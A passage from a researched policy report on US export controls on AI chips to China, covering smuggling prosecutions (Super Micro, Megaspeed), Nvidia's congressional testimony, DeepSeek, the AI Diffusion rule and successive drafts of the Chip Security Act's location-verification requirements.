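In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. The scheme allegedly began around October 2023, the same month CNAS guessed that smugglers were moving only hundreds of chips a year.

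The servers allegedly went first to a company in Southeast Asia. The $2.5 billion is the value of what that company bought, and prosecutors have not given a total for what reached China. According to Epoch AI's reading of the indictment, prosecutors explicitly trace $510 million worth of servers to China, all from April and May 2025, and allege that most of the rest also went there.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, as AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported. According to the indictment, he helped stage the dummy servers that a Commerce Department officer inspected in December 2025. Investigators obtained footage that allegedly shows him and another man using a hair dryer to peel off serial-number labels for the dummies.

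Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang was a fugitive when the Department of Justice announced the indictment in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but it does not establish what part, if any, Liaw played or how many servers reached China.

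Prosecutors have also brought smaller cases. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes the arrest that same March of three people who had allegedly certified that 750 servers, worth about $170 million, were not going to China. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people over alleged server exports, according to Prior's *Super Micro (NASDAQ: SMCI) Stock Price Slides* (2026). In November the Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

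### The Megaspeed investigation

The evidence against Megaspeed is much less complete. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI lists the difference of 50,000. Nvidia did not find those chips, but that does not show that anyone took them to China, so Epoch AI lets Megaspeed's contribution to its model fall to zero.

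In December 2026 Reuters reported on internal Megaspeed records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, totalling US$13.3 billion. AsiaOne carried the story as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), with the total in Singapore dollars. The contracts concerned Nvidia hardware that needs a US licence to go to China. Some of the largest were with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. But Reuters found no evidence in the records that hardware had reached China, and the records did not include the names of the final users of the computing power. The approvals also included deposits, loans and data center agreements, so their total is a poor guide to how many chips Megaspeed received.

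American officials were asking about Megaspeed by May 2025, when the Commerce Department requested Nvidia's sales records. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore had begun its own in February 2025, over possible false declarations about server purchases, according to Greenwood and Cameron in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*.

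On November 23, 2026, the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex over concerns about possible chip diversion. A blacklisting requires less proof than a conviction, and US authorities had not announced any criminal charges against Megaspeed by early December. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US rules.

### Nvidia's changing account

In 2025 Nvidia said publicly that it had found no evidence of anyone diverting its chips to China, although newspapers had already described large sales of those chips there. The company had limited reason to look harder. CNAS explains that under the export control law, exporters face criminal penalties only for willful violations, which encourages companies to check no more than the law requires.

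Megaspeed became a political scandal in the autumn of 2026, after reports that Alice Huang had a relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. In October, he described Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed as routine, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026). He resigned in November, but Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later.

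According to Representative Gregory Meeks, quoted in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026), Huang told House members in a prepared statement on December 1 that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips. Meeks said that by the end of an 11-hour interview, Huang had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had gone to China. The committee's Republican majority reported that Huang could not say why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed.

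Jensen Huang answered the Senate Banking Committee two days later. Nvidia's inspectors had got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look at some of the boxes. Huang told the chairman, Tim Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He blamed "sources of leakages" along a complicated supply chain, Gulf News reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling to China but denies knowingly breaking US rules*.

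When Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Huang about the earlier denials, he said they had not been lies, because he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. He also said Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. He thus conceded that smuggling happens, but not that Megaspeed took part or that Nvidia had known. He gave no number, so the concession adds little to the evidence on the scale of smuggling, but it means Nvidia's chief executive no longer disputes the basic problem that location verification is supposed to address.

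### Lawful sales, intermediaries and remote access

*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that Scott opened the hearing by listing smuggling, intermediaries in other countries and remote access as ways around export controls. Location checks are aimed at smuggling.

China has also obtained many Nvidia chips lawfully. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the earlier export limits, and CNAS cites a report that Nvidia shipped a million of them to China in 2024. A location check would place those chips in China. To distinguish them from smuggled chips, BIS would need to know which models, and later which individual shipments, it had allowed.

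An intermediary can break the rules without moving a chip to China, because the 2023 licence requirement also covers Chinese companies' purchases abroad. If a Chinese company buys chips in Malaysia through a front, investigators would have to find the violation in ownership records.

Location checks also don't detect remote access. The new American rules of November 2026 address it by requiring licences for some overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies on a large scale. CNAS and Epoch AI both leave remote access out of their smuggling estimates, though Apex alone prepaid Megaspeed and other suppliers around $4.2 billion to use Southeast Asian data centers, according to AsiaOne.

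Megaspeed's records include two amendments to an agreement of this kind, one for a $2.12 billion deposit on 615 computing systems and the other for a $1.52 billion order of 440 more. Location verification could have given investigators a useful lead on Megaspeed's 50,000 uncounted chips, but it could not have shown who was using the 86,000 that Nvidia found.

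## Tighter controls, DeepSeek and a new administration (December 2024 to July 2025)

By the autumn of 2024, newspapers had reported a large trade in smuggled AI chips, but the next American controls mainly targeted China's ability to make its own. On December 2, BIS restricted 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and added 140 organizations to the Entity List, as it announced in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip.

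CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains that memory mattered because only three companies, two South Korean and one American, dominated the market, and Huawei, which designs China's best-known AI chips, bought from them too. CSIS cites an estimate by the head of the research firm SemiAnalysis that this memory makes up roughly half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia AI chip. If the December controls made it harder for Huawei to make good chips, Chinese companies would presumably have paid more for Nvidia's, which may have made smuggling more profitable.

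The December package also gave exporters new red flags to look for. BIS had a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, so it relied on companies to check their own customers. CSIS saw signs that officials were frustrated with the results. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei and other Chinese firms had used shell companies to buy American chipmaking equipment. AI chip smugglers also used shell companies.

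In a minor part of the package, BIS clarified that export controls cover software keys that unlock particular hardware or renew an existing licence to use it. This matters for offline licensing because, under Petrie's 2024 design, a front company could obtain licence files and forward them to smuggled chips in China. The clarification would probably make forwarding a file an export violation in itself, but it gave BIS no new way to detect it.

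### The AI Diffusion rule and its country caps

On January 13, 2025, a week before Donald Trump took office, BIS released the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion rule. It took effect that day, but exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025).

The rule created a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Eighteen allies in the top tier kept nearly unrestricted access to American chips. China and other countries under American arms embargoes stayed under the existing restrictions. Almost all other countries fell into the middle tier, which ran "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia" (Rhodium Group, *Silent Saboteurs*, 2025).

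Each middle-tier country could import chips with a combined total processing performance of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. An H100 scores about 15,800, which gives

790,000,000 / 15,800 = 50,000 H100s.

According to CSIS, a single state-of-the-art AI data center might hold as many as 100,000 Nvidia chips, twice what the cap allowed a country over three years. Chips below the export-control threshold, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count toward the cap.

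Large data center operators could apply for approved status, under which BIS would give them allowances separate from the country's cap. In return, they had to meet conditions on ownership, cybersecurity, staff and supply chains, which BIS outlined in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

One aim of the rule, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, was to stop chips reaching China through third countries. A cap limits how many chips smugglers can draw from any one country, but it doesn't show where the chips go. BIS planned to count the computing power it had licensed for each country, and that count would be the same whether a country kept all 50,000 of its chips or let 10,000 of them go to China.

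A second rule, which took effect on January 16, addressed the use of front companies to get chips made. CSIS reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC this way. The rule required chip factories to presume that an advanced chip was a controlled AI chip unless the designer was approved or the factory could show otherwise. BIS later narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Location verification would not have helped, because Huawei had no reason to put an American tracking function into its own designs.

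### What DeepSeek reported, and what its cost left out

On January 20, 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. R1 performed about as well on many tests as OpenAI's best public reasoning model. Investors worried that developers might need far fewer chips than expected, and on January 27 Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, which took almost $600 billion off the company's value.

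Much of the alarm came from a training cost of about $5.6 million. DeepSeek had published that figure in December, in its paper on V3, the model from which it made R1. V3's training took 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800s, a number that also appears in Nvidia's internal records, according to *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (2026). DeepSeek multiplied it by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

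2.788 million × $2 ≈ $5.6 million.

DeepSeek wrote that it had used 2,048 of these chips, so the run would have taken about eight weeks.

The calculation covered only one successful training run, priced at chip rental rates, but many people took it for the cost of building DeepSeek's technology. DeepSeek's paper expressly excluded earlier research and experiments, and the figure also left out salaries and the further training that turned V3 into R1. A later House report, as described by CyberScoop, found that the trading firm High-Flyer had put at least $420 million into DeepSeek, about 75 times the advertised cost. High-Flyer also gave DeepSeek access to a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia A100s.

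The type of chip matters as much as the price. DeepSeek said it trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed for China with links slow enough to escape the October 2022 controls. Nvidia could lawfully sell the H800 there until the October 2023 revision, so DeepSeek could have trained V3 as it described without any smuggled chips.

DeepSeek also had help from Nvidia. In January 2026 Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary about records his committee had obtained from the company. According to the records, Nvidia's staff had helped DeepSeek train more efficiently through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware." Moolenaar argued that this support had let DeepSeek improve R1 dramatically. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, summarized the complaint as Nvidia helping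 DeepSeek get around the limits of a weakened chip. Policymakers in Washington could not have drawn that conclusion from DeepSeek's papers in January 2025.

### Had the controls failed, or were they leaking?

People who already disliked the export controls saw DeepSeek as proof that the controls had failed. A Chinese company had come close to the American leaders with weaker chips, and chip shortages may have pushed it to find better methods. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, told a House subcommittee that rivalry with China benefited nobody because people find ways to do things "differently, cheaper, and better", according to NYU Tandon's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang later called the restrictions a failure and said they had sped up China's own chip development.

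Supporters of the controls concluded the opposite, that the controls were holding DeepSeek back but too many chips were getting through. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. CSIS later wrote that DeepSeek had relied partly on smuggled chips and chips bought before the bans, and took this as a sign of gaps in enforcement. It still concluded that controls could delay Chinese developers without decisively stopping them.

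DeepSeek's efficiency does not settle which reading is right, since a company that cannot buy enough chips has a strong reason to use them well. The V3 run is also weak evidence about the effect of the stricter October 2023 rule, because Nvidia had sold H800s to China for months before that rule. A fair test would compare what DeepSeek achieved with what it could have achieved with unlimited H100s, which nobody can observe.

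The case for on-chip mechanisms depended heavily on which interpretation was right. If China could match American models with whatever chips it had, there was little point in paying to track the best ones. If the controls were working but leaking, better enforcement could make them more effective. Even then, smuggling was only one of China's sources of chips. It also bought weakened chips lawfully, which the government could stop by changing a rule, and it had bought chips before the bans, which no tracking system could recover.

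### April 2025: the H20 licence and the Select Committee's report

The new administration first closed the main lawful route for Nvidia's AI chips to reach China. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, the chip it had designed for that market after the October 2023 revision. Nvidia disclosed this on April 15 and warned that it could cost the company $5.5 billion. The requirement also made a chip's location better evidence of wrongdoing, because any H20 shipped from then on without a licence could not lawfully end up in China.

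On April 16, Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Select Committee's leading Democrat, released the committee's report *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The government had told Nvidia of its H20 decision a week earlier, so the report's publication did not prompt that decision, but both grew out of the same concern about Chinese AI. Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025) treated the two as connected.

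The House Select Committee's report accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to the Chinese Communist Party, shaping answers to fit party propaganda and training on material taken from American models, as the committee summarized in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025). The report also alleged that DeepSeek used tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips. The committee recommended wider export controls, better enforcement and preparation for "strategic surprise" from advanced AI, according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*.

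For the number of chips, the committee relied on SemiAnalysis, which estimated that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia processors, as Claims Journal (2025) reported. SemiAnalysis's own breakdown is revealing:

| Chip | SemiAnalysis's estimate | Could Nvidia lawfully sell it to China? |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Yes, before the October 2022 controls |
| H800 | 10,000 | Yes, until the October 2023 revision |
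| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | No, once the October 2022 controls applied |

On these figures, about 50,000 of the 60,000 chips could have reached DeepSeek legally. The smuggling allegation depends mostly on the 10,000 H100s, and some of those may have been outside China. SemiAnalysis estimated how many chips DeepSeek had access to, and a Chinese company could rent H100s in a foreign data center without importing them. The estimate is still a reason to investigate, because 10,000 H100s would be a large number to obtain without breaking the rules.

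The committee's members differed in how confidently they described the evidence. In *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the Democrats wrote only that the chips "may have been obtained" in breach of the controls. By April 25, the committee's weekly newsletter, *The Select* (2025), stated that Nvidia chips "were illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek through shell companies and outside vendors.

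On the day of the report, both leaders were still asking Nvidia for information about every customer in 11 Asian countries that had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020, including the chips' end users. They singled out Malaysia and Singapore. The Commerce Department was also still investigating whether DeepSeek had imported restricted chips through Singapore, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Nvidia had said in January that DeepSeek's computing complied with the export rules.

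The committee had made a plausible case that some of DeepSeek's chips were illegal, but it had not traced a particular shipment from Nvidia to DeepSeek. A working location system might have helped settle the matter. If the H100s were in China, they would have either transmitted a location there or stopped transmitting, and BIS could have asked the original buyers to explain.

### The end of the country caps

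The Diffusion rule never came into force in practice. On May 13, 2025, two days before most exporters had to comply, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its enforcement officials to ignore it. Its main objections, given in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), were that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by placing them in the second tier.

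BIS promised a replacement and issued three pieces of guidance on the same day. It warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend AI chips, described the possible consequences of letting Chinese developers train or run models on American chips, and advised American companies on protecting their supply chains against diversion. Kharon, a company that supplies data on sanctions and export controls, concluded that the administration was focusing more narrowly on China's access to chips and leaving most other countries alone.

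A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the Diffusion rule was still formally in effect. The Commerce Department had confirmed that it had begun withdrawing the rule but had not finished. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the department also abandoned a draft rule that would have required US permission to export AI chips anywhere in the world.

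BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion rule on November 19, 2026, eighteen months after promising to. The rule that removed it also tightened controls on sales to overseas data centers. It singled out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Commerce Secretary considered to have a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to CyberScoop. For data centers serving Chinese companies, the licence requirement began above a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. BIS had replaced a limit on almost every country with a short list of risky destinations and a test of who uses the chips.

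By the summer of 2025, the Trump administration had removed the Biden government's main defense against diversion of chips through third countries and announced large AI deals with Gulf states. It still wanted to keep advanced chips out of China. A mechanism that could track chips after sale offered a way to export more of them without giving up that goal.

### Location verification in the AI Action Plan

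On July 23, 2025, the White House published America's AI Action Plan. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reproduces much of it with comments from the think tank's staff. The plan's section on enforcing export controls directed the Commerce Department, the National Security Council and the White House science office to work with industry and "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" to make sure that advanced chips were not in "countries of concern".

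The wording fits the simpler form of location verification that IAPS had recommended in 2024, which only has to show that a chip is not in a forbidden country. The word "existing" also suggests that the administration did not intend to wait for new chips. But the plan only required officials to explore the idea. It set no deadline and imposed no requirements on companies. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, Creative Enforcement* (2025) reported the recommendation alongside the bipartisan bill that would have made such checks compulsory.

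The same section also recommended that the Commerce Department work with intelligence officials to find out where smugglers were diverting chips, and then have staff carry out more checks in those countries, especially where BIS had no officer. Geoff Gertz of CNAS welcomed the recommendation and urged the administration to push Congress for a larger BIS budget.

In August, Michael Kratsios, who ran the White House science office and had helped write the plan, confirmed to Bloomberg that officials were discussing software and physical changes to chips for "better location-tracking". Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China* included his remarks and reported that people familiar with the early talks had mentioned delay-based checks, the method IAPS had proposed sixteen months earlier.

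### Why the politics favored enforcement

Keeping Nvidia's best chips out of China was one of the few AI policies that Republicans and Democrats could agree on in 2025. The Select Committee's Republican and Democratic leaders both supported its report, and the Chip Security Act, introduced in May, had sponsors from both parties. A member of Congress could support location verification without taking a position on whether AI threatened human survival, whereas treaty verification made sense only to people who already wanted limits on AI training.

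The Trump administration was openly suspicious of such limits. In the Action Plan, it complained that too many international bodies had promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies. It preferred to coordinate controls with groups of allies rather than rely on treaty bodies. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance had warned that onerous regulation could paralyze AI development.

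This change was limited. Michael Depp of CNAS called the plan's passage on international bodies a "rhetorical doubling down" on doubts the United States had held for some time. The Biden administration had signed the Bletchley Declaration, but it had not proposed a treaty to cap training runs, and it had used its power over chips mainly to control exports. The new administration therefore had no official project on treaty verification to abandon, but it made an agreement with China look less likely, which gave researchers who wanted quick results another reason to work on enforcement.

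The Action Plan called for selling complete packages of American AI technology to every country willing to join an American alliance, an approach that Janet Egan of CNAS contrasted with the Biden administration's emphasis on restriction. Location verification suited the new approach because officials could approve more sales and then look for chips that went missing. But buyers might not trust chips that Washington could track. CSIS warned that compulsory tracking could undermine the plan's goal of making American technology the world's preferred choice, and argued for giving BIS more investigators instead.

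In July the administration allowed H20 sales to China again. Within weeks the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the chip. According to CSIS, the regulators cited claims by American experts that the chips could reveal a user's location or be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that the H20 had any back door. The United States had not yet required such functions, but discussion of them had already given Beijing an argument against buying American chips.

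The reversal also made an H20's presence in China poor evidence of smuggling again. Gertz wrote that the change had left many allies unsure of American strategy on chip exports.

### Testing the causes against the dates

Several events might explain why on-chip mechanisms became a tool against smuggling, but the order of events rules out the simplest version of some explanations.

| Proposed cause | When it appeared | Enforcement proposals that came before it | What it could explain |
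|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI chips | October 2022, tightened October 2023 | None of the 2024 designs | Why researchers began designing for export controls |
| Reports of large-scale smuggling | July to September 2024 | The RAND and CNAS studies, Petrie's offline licensing and IAPS's location checks | Why CNAS put smuggling first in December 2024 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | All of these, and CNAS's call to begin with location verification | Greater political attention in 2025 |
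| New administration and the end of the caps | January to May 2025 | The same proposals | The July recommendation in the Action Plan |

The shift toward export-control enforcement began before DeepSeek released R1. Petrie's licensing design and IAPS's plan for location checks both dated from April 2024, nine months before the release. In July 2024, the Senate Appropriations Committee asked for a report on on-chip mechanisms for export control. By the time Nvidia's shares fell, CNAS had also recommended that policymakers begin with location verification.

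DeepSeek may still have increased demand for ideas that were already available. Before January 2025, the case for stopping chip smuggling depended on what Chinese developers might do with the chips. Afterward, politicians could point to a Chinese model that millions of people were using and to an estimate that its developer had 10,000 H100s. The Select Committee made this argument in a report calling for stronger enforcement, which came less than a month before the Chip Security Act.

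That sequence suggests that DeepSeek influenced policy, but other events in the same months may have done so too. The smuggling reports of 2024 were still recent, Singapore had charged three men in February over server transactions, and the Diffusion rule was approaching its compliance date. The Action Plan's passage on enforcement based its proposals on the need to deny computing power to foreign adversaries and did not mention DeepSeek. Commenting on that passage, Caleb Withers of CNAS connected location verification to the growth of smuggling and to his colleagues' June paper. Congress might well have taken up chip tracking even if DeepSeek had never released R1, though perhaps later or with less support.

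The timing also counts against the end of the caps as an explanation for the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill a few days before BIS announced that it was dropping the Diffusion rule. He may have expected the decision, but the announcement cannot have prompted him. The end of the caps better explains the Action Plan, which came ten weeks after the announcement, when the administration still had to give exporters a replacement rule.

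Tighter export controls best explain the timing of the shift from treaty verification to export-control enforcement, though the important rules were those of 2022 and 2023. They gave researchers a law that their proposals could help enforce and an agency that had asked for ideas. The December 2024 controls and the Diffusion rule came too late to start the shift, but they could add to its momentum by making American chips scarcer in China and by showing how unpopular it was to restrict whole countries.

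Public arguments from the period support this account but don't prove it. IAPS's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework* asked for a "strong, streamlined successor" to the Diffusion rule that would use existing technology to combat illegal re-exports of AI chips. IAPS had described such a technology a year earlier, and the search for a new rule gave it a chance to promote the idea. In December, CNAS had explained its own preference by citing the scale of smuggling and how soon location verification could be ready.

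These are reasons for wanting better enforcement, but neither organization explained why it, or the field, had put enforcement ahead of treaties. Kratsios's remarks and the Action Plan did not address the question either. There is little direct testimony from researchers, their funders or congressional staff. Some researchers may have concluded that smuggling was the more urgent problem. Others may have kept the goals of 2023 and chosen the argument that policymakers in Washington were ready to hear.

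## The Chip Security Act (May 2025 to December 2026)

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on May 8, 2025. A week later, eight House members from both parties introduced a House version in response to reports that smugglers were taking controlled AI chips to China, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who sponsored the House bill, then revised it several times. His first text would have given the Commerce Department six months to require location verification on exported AI chips. His June 2026 text starts with a study and would let the department accept inspections or company statements instead of requiring any function in the chip.

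### What the first version required

The original U.S. House text of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) covered categories 3A090 and 4A090 and a few related ones. Within 180 days of enactment, every covered product would need a location verification mechanism before export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The bill called for techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day it became law, without naming one. This favored pings, because they could run on chips already in production.

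Export licence holders would also have to promptly report to BIS any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. The department could keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and later versions of the bill kept this optional. In November 2026, Rehman argued in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the record should be compulsory because it would help enforcement now and could help verify a treaty later. Rehman is a blogger with no legal experience, but IAPS and Shavit had also wanted a central register.

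The May text also gave the department a year to study further mechanisms. It had to examine protection against tampering, workload verification, and ways to change how an illicitly acquired chip functions. For each method, it had to estimate the cost, the effect on the chip's performance, the risk of new security flaws, and what it would cost an opponent to defeat the method on a large scale. Within another two years, the department would have to require any of these mechanisms that the Secretary of Commerce judged appropriate.

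The study's goals went beyond smuggling to include any national security or foreign policy objective the Secretary thought appropriate. The first version could therefore have led to compulsory workload verification, the mechanism a treaty on AI training would need most, about three years after becoming law. But it ordered only a study, and its sponsors promoted the bill as a way to stop smuggling.

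### Audits and company statements become alternatives

Huizenga's draft of July 15, 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to one year and listed four kinds of mechanism that could satisfy the requirement:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic certification by an American company or its subsidiary that all the chips are accounted for, provided that it keeps continuous and secure control of them;
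- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server;
- any other method that the department decides can establish a chip's location with "significant confidence".

The draft also said that a mechanism must "secure" the chips, whereas the May text had required exporters to outfit the chips with one. An auditor with a list of serial numbers can meet the new wording without changing anything inside a chip, so from July 2025 onward the leading bill on hardware-enabled mechanisms no longer necessarily required chips to have them.

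There were good reasons for the change. An American cloud company that runs its own data center in Japan already knows where its chips are, so it would learn little from a ping. Some data centers are air-gapped (not connected to outside networks), so their chips can't respond to a landmark server.

But the methods differ greatly in how well they would work against a smuggler. A reseller in Malaysia could not certify its own chips, because only an American company or its subsidiary could do that, and only for chips it controlled. The reseller might still pass an audit by using dummy servers, as prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege smugglers did. Rehman also objected to the word "periodic", which does not require inspections to be random or unannounced, as some nuclear inspections are. An owner who knows the date can move or borrow equipment before the auditors arrive. The department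 could fix this in its regulations, but the bill doesn't require it to.

In August Huizenga prepared the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), which would have attached the bill to that year's defense act. This discussion draft kept the four methods and the one-year deadline but was visibly unfinished. A bracketed question remained in the text about what record exporters were to help maintain, and the report on the study of further mechanisms was due a year before the study itself.

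Under both drafts, chips with improved mechanisms could qualify for faster export licensing, a modest version of the bargain that CNAS had proposed in January 2024. The department could also extend export controls to foreign-made AI chips that depended on American technology, so that foreign rivals would not gain by selling chips without tracking.

### The committee's text and the June 2026 amendment

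The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill on March 26, 2026. The Super Micro indictment a week earlier had made the effort more urgent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote, while Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* reported a 42–0 vote. Huizenga said technical assistance from the Trump administration and feedback from industry had improved the text, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

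Under the main requirement in the March text, which Rehman quotes, each exported chip would need a mechanism that could reliably verify whether someone had illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern", to the maximum extent practicable. This requirement no longer mentions location. The department would have a year to put it in place.

The March text had a stricter reporting rule than the original. The May 2025 version required a company to report only when it obtained credible information that something was wrong. The March version required a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. The company would then have to account for a chip that stopped responding, which removes the easiest way to avoid a ping.

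According to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at an average cost of $240,000 each a year, or $12 million in total through 2031. They would write regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate does not mention staff to investigate chips that fail a check, though those investigations would probably be the hardest work the bill created. The office also expected BIS to refuse more export licences.

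Huizenga's latest public version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated June 28, which he wrote for the next annual defense bill. For an initial assessment, the Commerce Department would have to consult companies, security experts and academics, identify mechanisms, estimate their costs, and recommend a set that is technically feasible and cost-effective. The department's report would be due after 210 days, proposed regulations after 270 days and a final rule after a year.

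| Version | Deadline for the first requirement | What the mechanism must do | Reports to BIS | Further mechanisms after study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 180 days | Implement location verification | Required on credible information | Compulsory if the Secretary finds them appropriate |
| July 2025 | One year | Implement location verification; audits, certification and pings all qualify | Required on credible information | Compulsory if appropriate, with incentives for companies |
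| August 2025 | One year | Permit location verification by the same methods | Required on credible information | Compulsory if the Secretary identifies any, with incentives for companies |
| March 2026 | One year | Reliably verify whether a chip was illegally diverted, as far as practicable | Required when a mechanism cannot rule out diversion | Optional |
| June 2026 | One year, after a 210-day study | The same, as far as the study's recommendations allow | Optional | Optional |

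The provision in the last row gives the department broad discretion. The department must require only the mechanisms it recommends, so a cautious report could lead to a narrower rule. The March text had made reporting compulsory, but under the later text the final rule "may include" it. The department could also vary requirements by region and company, such as by demanding pings in countries where smugglers are active and accepting company statements elsewhere.

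Although Huizenga loosened other parts of the bill, the June version has a stricter waiver than the August 2025 draft. That draft had let the Secretary waive the requirements on seven days' notice to Congress if extended controls failed to deal with foreign competition. Under the June version, the Secretary must give 30 days' notice and find that the mechanisms are an undue burden on competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that existing export powers can't solve the problem. The June text also keeps a broad duty to supply information. The 2025 texts let the department demand details for its record only from licence holders. According to the Congressional Budget Office, the March 2026 text extended this to companies without a licence that help produce, sell or transfer the chips. The June text covers anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing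 or physically securing them. Because diversion often happens after a chip has passed through several resellers, this wider coverage may matter as much as the choice of mechanism.

### Disabling chips and inspecting workloads

No version of the bill would require chips to shut down or require anyone to inspect their workloads. The May 2025 text came closest: it would have required the department to study both and could have made them compulsory later. By August 2025 Huizenga had removed both from the study list. The department could still study workload verification under a provision covering "any other method" of preventing unauthorized use, but the bill would no longer require it to.

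The July 2025 draft also added a rule of interpretation, which the August and June amendments kept. Under this rule, nothing in the bill directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or hardware-based location checks. The June text rewords the latter as location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

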